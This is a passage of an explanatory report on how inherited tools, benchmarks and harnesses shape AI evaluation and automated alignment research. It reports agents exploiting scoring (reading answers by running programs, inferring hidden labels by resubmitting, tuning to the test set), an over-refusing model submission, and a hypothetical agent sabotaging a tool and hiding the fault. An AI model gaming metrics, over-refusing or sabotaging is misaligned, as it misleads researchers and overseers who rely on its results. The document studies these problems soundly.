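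Studies also find that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

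Checking how confident the models are doesn't solve this problem either. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory test, models from two companies were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem, because they offer only a few wrong answers, often including tempting ones. A program can go wrong in many more ways. But the 81 identical pairs show that two programs can still have the same fault.

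Researchers could deliberately make the versions more different. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers study how parts fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than relying on chance. One agent could write a fast program and another a slow, simple one that uses a different method. But this won't help if both agents start from the same mistaken description of the idea.

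### Checks that need no second program

Some checks need neither a second program nor a known answer. For instance, moving one of three points inside their triangle can't enlarge the smallest circle that contains them. If the point at (5, 1) moves to (5, 0.5), the smallest circle still has a radius of 5. The circle through all three points grows from a radius of 13 to more than 25, so this check reveals the agents' mistake. An agent could run thousands of such checks with little computation, but somebody has to think of the right property first.

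Known-answer tests can miss rare faults if the cases are chosen at random. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Even the worst program in Ron and colleagues' experiment, which failed on about 1% of inputs, had a 12% chance of passing them all. A single test with a well-chosen triangle would do better than hundreds of random cases.

A formal proof can show that a tool meets its specification for every possible input. An agent could write the proof, and a small trusted program could check each step, so nobody would have to trust the agent. But the proof can't show that the specification is the right one. A tool could correctly compute the circle through three points, for example, when the researcher needs something else.

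A researcher with a new kind of measurement can instead plant an effect in the data and check whether the tool finds it. Bloom's developers did this by giving models hidden instructions to behave oddly. An equally useful check is to run the tool on data with the effect removed, for example by shuffling the labels at random. If the tool still finds an effect, something is wrong. Both checks let the researcher compare the tool's result with a known answer. Their weakness is that a real effect may not look like the planted one.

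Reviews by another model seem less dependable. Lange and colleagues tuned three AI reviewers to detect different kinds of fault in kernels. The reviewers were right 73% to 82% of the time on small test sets where guessing would have scored about 50%. Current models would probably do better. Bingmann argues in *Vibe Coding, QWERTY, and US Healthcare* (2026) that something other than AI should validate the tests and specifications that keep coding agents on track. Because models share so many errors, this is sensible advice, at least for a tool's most important checks. Such validation would matter even more if an agent sabotaged a tool, since the agent could hide the fault where it expected nobody to look.

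### Faults in inherited tools

Inherited tools can contain serious faults too. People screened the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, before its release in 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed to solve. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if the other 362 were sound. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

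FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems, had faults on a similar scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. By then both benchmarks had been in use for more than a year, and anyone who had used them to compare models had relied on some faulty answers or tests.

Wide use did help expose the faults. OpenAI could focus on 138 suspicious problems because many attempts by different models had shown where failures were common. Both benchmarks were also prominent enough to make a large audit worthwhile. A researcher who has tried a custom benchmark on two or three models has much less evidence, and could easily mistake a faulty test for a hard problem.

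## What does it cost to re-establish baselines on a new tool?

Even a new tool with no faults can produce scores that can't be reliably compared with published ones. Suppose a researcher trains a new kind of network on a private library and gets a score of 71. The best published score for an older method is 68, but its developers used PyTorch. The extra three points may come from the new method or from the new library. If the older method would score 72 on the private library, the new method is worse, but the researcher would have to rerun the older method there to find out.

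People who work with an inherited tool can often copy such baselines from earlier papers. On a new tool, the researcher has to measure them, at a cost of

M = m × k × c + H

where *m* is the number of existing methods to compare with, *k* is how many times each one runs, *c* is the cost of a run, and *H* is the cost of measuring people, if the comparison needs that. With 8 methods, 5 runs of each and $400 a run (all invented numbers), the bill is $16,000 before anyone has measured a person. It stays the same whether an agent wrote the library for $250 or a team of engineers spent a year on it.

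Baseline runs must be repeated because training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the results looked as if they came from two different algorithms. They also found that separate implementations of the same algorithm could perform very differently, so moving to a new library can change a baseline's results.

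If single runs vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of

σ × √(2/k)

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points and each method gets five runs, the standard error of the difference between two methods' averages is about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one method is better. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, which raises the cost from $16,000 to $64,000. A slow tool also makes each run more expensive. On a library 5.8 times slower than PyTorch, as VibeTensor was in one test, a $400 run costs $2,320 and the original 40 runs cost about $93,000.

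### How much a harness can change a score

When researchers test AI agents, the tool most likely to distort a comparison is the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. In September 2026 its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for six settings of how much the model reasons (costs here are to the nearest $1,000):

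| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Gain in points | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

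With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the Standard harness, and for less money. The twelve results in the table cost a total of about $360,000 for one model, which gives a rough idea of *c* for a demanding benchmark.

Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. As The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same mistaken comparison in its own launch coverage. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how retained reasoning and condensed conversations helped Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed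 all six levels with these features.

The effect may extend beyond OpenAI's models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands makes the harness it used, so its claim needs an independent check. If the claim is right, anyone who compared Astra on a new harness with Opus 5 on the old one would have credited Astra with a gain that came from the harness.

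ARC Prize now reports scores from a common harness, to compare models under the same conditions, and from providers' own harnesses, to show how well each model can do. Someone with a bespoke harness also has to choose which of these to measure, and measuring both roughly doubles the number of runs.

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes smaller effects in more ordinary tests. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, one model scored from 74% to 80% with different prompts and settings, but the test has only 198 multiple-choice science questions, so that spread could be chance.

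Some differences in scores come from outside the test. Epoch AI ran the same open models through several hosting companies and found that some cut answers short or returned errors, which counted as wrong answers. The problem was worst for newer models, which researchers most want to compare. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on a test of tool-using agents differed by 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to the model. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it hasn't measured the effect.

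Published scores can be good enough for a simple test. When Epoch AI repeated developers' GPQA measurements, most of the published scores were close to its own. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one exception: Anthropic claimed 65%, and Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. A researcher with a new multiple-choice test program might therefore check two or three published scores and accept the rest. For agents that take many steps, the evidence favours rerunning all the baselines.

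### METR's change of instrument

METR's time horizon shows what happens when an organisation replaces a well-known measuring tool. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. METR gives each model many tasks, records which attempts succeed, and fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

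Here *h* is the time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) changed both the tasks and the software. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced Vivaria, a harness it had built for itself in 2023, with Inspect, a widely used free one from the UK AI Security Institute. METR still had to measure the old results again, even though it was moving to a shared tool.

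METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others had never been close to the best of their time, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness. Developers had withdrawn others from public access, so METR could not have rerun them at any price. It had tested two models, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before they became unavailable.

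The time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, from 289 minutes to 320. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose, progress looked faster. The horizon's doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although no model had changed. The new doubling time is within the old margin of error, and METR considers the new tasks an improvement. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for the strongest models less uncertain.

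METR ran some models on both harnesses to separate the effect of the software from the effect of the tasks. The table gives time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
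| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with the new software, so its higher estimate came from the new tasks. METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of the changes overall. Sonnet 4.5's estimate rose by 42 minutes with the switch, but chance can explain a difference of that size. Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores, and both did better on Vivaria, the old software, perhaps because its prompts happened to suit them.

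In March METR found a mistake in its own statistics. Its curve-fitting program had penalised steep curves, which inflated the time horizons of recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowers them by up to 20%, so January's figures for models such as Opus 4.5 were somewhat too high. The correction took little work because METR could refit the curves to attempts it had already recorded, whereas new tasks or a new harness require new attempts. An automated researcher should therefore keep every raw result, not just the final scores.

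M recurs in a fast-moving field, and the new instrument did not last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In November, METR published another update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

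### Timing people

METR's measurements also need human baselines, the *H* in the formula. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or security to do the tasks under timed conditions. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 had only estimates. Long tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, because those models already succeed at nearly all the short ones.

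METR has estimated how unreliable these times are. If *n* people finish a task, it treats the logarithm of their average time as having a standard error of 0.78/√n. (The average is a geometric mean, which suits times that vary by multiples.) One person's time is then within a factor of about 2.7 of the true value in 80% of cases. With three people the factor falls to 1.8, but reaching 1.3 would take about 15 people. When the time is estimated without timing anyone, the factor is almost 4.

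More estimates do not simply cancel these errors out, because the longest tasks on the list are disproportionately ones whose times people overestimated. The strongest models' horizons are therefore probably too long. One of METR's calculations suggests that correcting for this might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, then about 12 hours, by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how large the reduction should be.

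Having three people complete each of the 26 untimed tasks would take at least 624 hours, or $62,400 at an assumed $100 an hour. The real cost would be higher because many of the tasks take longer than eight hours and some people fail. Games are much cheaper. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person came once, the session fees totaled about $57,500.

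Human baselines mostly depend on the task, not the harness. This let METR keep most of its human times when it moved to Inspect, although it revised the times of 26 tasks for other reasons. But an off-path idea that needs a new kind of task may have no existing human times.

### Carrying old results over

The cheapest way to reduce M is to run only some of the old methods on the new tool. If the tool shifts all their results by about the same amount, the researcher can measure that shift on a few methods and apply it to the rest. In METR's five comparisons on the old tasks, horizons were on average about 6% shorter on Inspect than on Vivaria, but individual results ranged from 35% shorter to 34% longer. The average is therefore a reasonable correction for a trend through many models, but a poor one for any single model.

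Applying the same correction to every model's score would fail on ARC-AGI-3. The Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score at maximum effort and 61.5 points with no reasoning. When the shift varies this much between settings of one model, we can't safely assume it is the same across models.

METR couldn't easily re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old estimates to the new estimates for later models. This gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, the same as before. The result assumes that the three old estimates would not have changed on the new tasks, which is uncertain because the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell. If the estimates for the oldest models had fallen too, the trend would be steeper.

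Statistical linking makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. A typical linking model has the same shape as METR's curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with ability. Suppose a is 1 for two tests, and a model that has taken both scores 50% on the old one and 27% on the new one. The new test is then one unit harder. If another model has taken only the new test and scored 50%, it is one unit more able than the first, and would be expected to score about 73% on the old test. One shared model has made the comparison possible, so the researcher doesn't have to run everything.

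The Epoch Capabilities Index uses linking to put many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI first rescales each score so that 0 means random guessing and 1 means the highest score possible. For example, the original FrontierMath Tier 4 had errors in 40% of its problems, so the highest possible score was 60%. A model that scored 30% would therefore get a rescaled score of 0.5. If a model has also taken the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only that result. When Epoch AI has several results for a model on one benchmark, from different settings or hosting companies, it uses the highest.

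The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Epoch AI supports this by comparing how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for different kinds. These correlations are high enough to make an overall index useful, but a model can still be much better at one kind of work than its index suggests. The method also takes the highest score, so a better harness can make a model look more capable.

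People already draw important conclusions from combined scores. In November 2026 METR reported, using Anthropic's own benchmark index, that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

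Linking suits a new tool that measures the same thing as the old one, only better. But an off-path researcher often builds a benchmark because the existing ones miss something. If its scores correlate strongly with scores on the old tests, it may not have captured anything new. If they don't, the linking model's main assumption is wrong for that benchmark, and the researcher has to run the old methods on it.

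### What agents can take over

Agents could save a lot of work by installing each old method, adapting it to the new tool, starting the runs, restarting those that crash and collecting the scores. Re-running the baselines may still take longer than a night. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day but in practice take at least one to two weeks because of broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and the search for attempts that exploited the scoring. METR already uses language models to help find suspicious attempts, which several people then review.

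Current agents can do some parts of re-establishing baselines much better than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involve launching them. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Launching a run at OpenAI is probably harder than repeating a small published experiment, so agents may do better with ordinary baselines.

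Labour is only part of the cost, however. Suppose a person needs two days to adapt and run each of the eight methods in the invented example. At $800 a day, this adds $12,800 to the $16,000 for computation, for a total of $28,800. If agents make the labour 20 times cheaper, the total falls to $16,640, a saving of 42%. The optimistic version of the off-path cost assumes that agents cut the cost of re-measurement twentyfold, which is possible only if computation costs almost nothing. Agents also need computation. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, which equals the cost of six runs in the invented example.

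An agent running baselines unattended may also adapt an old method badly, so that the method scores too low and the new idea looks better than it is. The researcher may not notice, because the result is the one they hoped for. A sensible precaution is to have the agent reproduce the published score on the inherited tool before it moves the method to the new one. That requires more runs, but agents can do them with little supervision.

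Agents can't shorten the time people need for a task. METR estimated in January that the length of tasks the best models can do has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If that continues, the tasks used to test them will have to get about seven times longer each year. At $100 an hour, timing one person on a 16-hour task costs $1,600, and a year later, timing one person on a 112-hour task would cost $11,200. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, says that even the current, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years to collect, and expects that eventually the measure won't be worth maintaining in its original form.

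## What have automated alignment researchers inherited, and what have they built?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Like METR's work, it relies on measurements that take a lot of effort to set up, and so far people have done this work for the agents that do alignment research. If later agents keep using the same benchmarks, models and libraries, choices people make now could shape the field for years. Two projects at Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what such agents inherit and what they build themselves.

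### A weak teacher and a strong student

In spring 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. In the main task, the student had to learn which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using the teacher's often mistaken labels. The score was the performance gap recovered:

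PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. In an invented example, the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the agents, because the researchers only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let them tune their methods to the test set.

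Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods did on other data. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had previously scored 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training software. The gain was half a point, which could be chance.

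People gave the agents the problem, both models, the datasets, the metric and the scoring server, as well as code for training and running models and working versions of the baselines. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the released code, lists PyTorch and popular libraries for loading, training and running language models among the code's requirements. The agents built the training methods on top of these.

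Some of these methods were elaborate. One that scored 0.93 first trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the student's internal activity, to separate true from false without any labels. Training then favours examples on which the probe and the teacher agree. Finally, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves it in whichever direction raises this score:

average of (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

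Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and *p′* is the same probability after the two replies swap places. A student with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.2 is confident and nearly consistent, and scores 0.72. One with 0.9 both times favors whichever reply comes first, and scores 0.16. The agent had written its own metric for training, but PGR was still the measure of whether the method was any good.

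The choice of models also affected which ideas did well, apparently a case of the research-tool lottery inside an automated project. Wen and colleagues picked small models, partly to keep each training run under two hours. Ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough, though these ideas might work on larger ones.

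People also supplied some of the variety by giving each agent in the main run a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. They still scored almost three times as high as the humans, but well below 0.97.

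Wen and colleagues had to keep defending the metric against exploits. On the coding task, where the student had to judge whether programs were correct, some agents ran the programs and read off the answers. Other agents worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had put a lot of effort into preventing exploits but had not predicted these, and they disqualified the entries.

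### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a wider range of problems in August. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

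The researchers chose three to five public benchmarks for each failure, and another that they kept hidden from the agents. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and that the test brought out the intended behaviour. The agents' score on benchmark *b* was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

closed_b = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

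The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if any one share is low. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The best method for each failure closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten failures, the best method also improved performance on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

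Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The rules allowed these drops. With only 200 test prompts, the check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. It is clearer that the agents were cheaper. The researchers received $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs.

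Thirty agent runs that began from a human researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty that didn't. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure.

### How alike the methods were

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and for most failures they mostly used one approach. Ninety-eight percent of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. Ninety-five percent of those against power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant literature, which the agents surveyed before they began.

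The agents assembled their own training data, but in familiar ways. About 94% of methods used examples that a program generated from templates, 88% used an existing public dataset, and 74% used the target model's own outputs. Some of this uniformity came from the rules, which barred agents from copying a stronger model's answers and so left the target's own outputs as an obvious source. Reinforcement learning rarely fits into half an hour on one GPU, and this limit, rather than the agents' preference, explains why only two of the 1,601 methods relied mainly on it.

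Giving the agents different starting points worked less well than it had in spring. In one test on jailbreaks, each of five agents began with a different human proposal. Chen and colleagues measured variety by entropy. If *H* is the entropy in bits, the variety is the same as that of

2^H

equally common approaches. These teams began at 1.9 bits, or about 3.7 approaches, compared with 1.5 bits for teams that shared one proposal. The advantage had gone after about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 approaches. The two studies used different problems and different versions of Claude, so it isn't clear why separate directions helped in one and not in the other.

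A stricter intervention, in which another model rejected every proposal an expert might have predicted, raised the best score against sycophancy from 23% to 34% but left the score against power seeking at 41%. In longer test conversations, though, the unusual method was much safer than the conventional one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. There was one such run per failure, so this is only a hint that the conventional approach wasn't the best available.

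### Who chose the target

In both studies, people chose the metric. They left much more of the method to the agents, as the table shows.

| | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-failures study |
|---|---|---|
| Metric and test data | People | People |
| Models to train | People | People |
| Training data | People | Agents, mostly from public datasets, templates and the model's outputs |
| Starting directions | People, in the main run | Agents, in the main runs |
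| Training methods | Agents | Agents |
| Survey of earlier work | Not part of the set-up | Agents |

Chen and colleagues' other experiments show how much depends on that choice. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page. The team was scored on a single benchmark and closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, its winning method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so the model got worse on the second.

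In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of behaviour at once. Their target was a score from Petri, a tool that has one model provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge rate the result. The highest-scoring submission reached 48, but Chen and colleagues also measured refusals, and they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, it would have beaten the best submission they accepted, which scored 21.6.

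Petri was also the target when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But these figures come from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 had optimised for, so the trained version and the released model may be less alike in other situations.

People outside Anthropic have had similar trouble with metrics. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where agents told to raise a score often misunderstood the intent of the task. Each run also left a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. A badly chosen metric may therefore go unnoticed for some time.

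Which problems get attention can also depend on which ones have metrics. According to *Takes on automating alignment*, agents are especially good at long tasks that give quick feedback. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem is "unusually well-suited to automation". Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark, so agents have no score to improve. Automated alignment research is therefore likely to grow fastest on problems that already have a fast, automatic score, whether or not they are the most important.

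These set-ups can also spread, because both teams released their code. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) did the same for *A3*, whose agent also trains models to fix safety failures. The next researcher can start with a working set of models, datasets and scores. This saves a lot of effort, but it gives the models, datasets and scores chosen first a lead in users, and that kind of lead keeps old tools in place.

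### Code and trained artifacts in interpretability

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a useful test of how much of this inheritance agents could replace. TransformerLens is code, a free Python library that lets researchers record the numbers inside a language model as it runs, or change them and see what happens. Gemma Scope is a collection of trained artifacts, which are files of numbers produced by long training runs. It contains hundreds of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind made for its Gemma 2 models.

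A sparse autoencoder translates a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to understand. Suppose one layer of the model produces a list *x* of *d* numbers. In its basic form, the autoencoder turns this into a much longer list *f* of *m* features, then tries to rebuild the original:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make this as small as possible:

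|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active for any piece of text. Researchers then label a feature by looking at which texts activate it.

An agent could replace much of the code cheaply. PyTorch already has functions for reading and changing a network's internal values, and the agent can test a recording tool by checking that it doesn't alter the original model's outputs. Agents in both Anthropic studies already wrote such programs when they needed them. The method that scored 0.93 trains a probe on each layer of the student, and 24% of the methods in the August study steer or edit a model's internal activity. The agents could do this without a collection like Gemma Scope, because a probe is small and quick to train.

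Replacing a trained artifact also takes computation, which cheap code doesn't reduce. If the model has *P* parameters and the training text has *n* tokens, a single autoencoder needs roughly

2Pn + 12dmn

arithmetic operations. The first term is for running the model, and the second is for training the autoencoder's 2dm main weights, at about six operations per weight per token. Take a model with 2 billion parameters, 4 billion tokens of text, d = 2,000 and m = 16,000 (round numbers for illustration). The total is about 1.75 × 10¹⁹. A GPU that manages 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 16 hours, or about $50 at $3 an hour.

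An agent could therefore replace one small autoencoder for less than it cost to rebuild gotree. By the same calculation, an autoencoder with a million features instead of 16,000 would take 104 hours and cost about $310. For a single autoencoder on a model with 200 billion parameters, just running the model would take almost 1,500 hours and cost about $4,400. A large collection needs hundreds of autoencoders, and its builders would also have to pay for failed attempts and for storing huge amounts of recorded activity.

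A new autoencoder would also lack the old one's labels. Features come out of training in an arbitrary order, so a finding about feature 4,071 in one autoencoder doesn't apply to feature 4,071 in another. Language models can write new labels, but researchers would have to match published findings to the new features or repeat the work. Gemma Scope therefore gives researchers a reason to study Gemma 2 even when another model suits their question better, and better coding agents only partly remove that reason.

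Sharing one artifact also risks repeating its errors across many studies. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) expect agents' errors to be more correlated than people's because agents share weights, data and training. They also point out that research outputs share assumptions and methods, which can make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. If a hundred automated studies used the same autoencoder and it missed an important feature, all hundred could miss it. An agent with enough computation could guard against this by training a second autoencoder and repeating the key result.

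### Whether to prepare tools now or wait

Some researchers want to make safety tools easier for agents to use, while others may reasonably expect agents to solve the problem themselves. Most proposals for making the tools easier to use date from 2025, when agents had trouble with specialised libraries. Interpretability researchers who used Claude 3.7 found that it made small mistakes with PyTorch, such as using an option that some versions lack. With specialised packages, it misunderstood what the main functions did. It repeatedly mishandled NNsight, a library for looking inside models, even when given working examples.

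They suggested putting a package's code into a single file that an agent can read, indexing its documentation, and writing guides based on the mistakes agents make. To write a guide, an agent tries typical tasks, records what it got wrong, and looks for better solutions. A fresh agent then attempts the tasks with only the guide. They also proposed ready-made environments where an agent can vary one part of an experiment but can't edit the scoring code.

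The best argument for starting now is timing. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by someone at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a period of three months to three years could largely determine how AI turns out. It recommends having evaluations, monitoring systems and research proposals ready before that period begins, so that each new model can immediately help make the next one safer. In interpretability, for example, labelling features and checking their quality are repetitive enough to automate early. It predicts that later AI systems will make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but argues that a head start of even a few months is worth the work.

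The best argument for waiting is that tools designed around the weaknesses of today's agents can hold back later ones. Wen and colleagues saw this happen when their agents did worse with a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing than with no prescribed workflow. They also built two tools for searching the agents' shared findings, and both worked less well than copying the findings into each agent's own files. Willison's experience also supports waiting, since his agents could use a brand-new tool after reading its help text.

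Waiting can also save labour on large projects. Suppose a big project would take seven months today but two months with the agents available six months from now. A team that spends those six months on ten small projects and then does the big one finishes all eleven projects in eight months.

A simple condition separates the two positions. Suppose a guide takes *b* days to write, *u* people use it, it saves each of them *s* days a month, and agents will no longer need it after *T* months. It is worth writing if

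u × s × T > b

If a guide takes 20 days to write and saves ten users half a day each a month, it recovers the time spent on it in four months. If an agent can write most of it in an afternoon, the guide is worth writing even if it is useful only for a short time. The disagreement is then mainly about preparations that take a long time to make.

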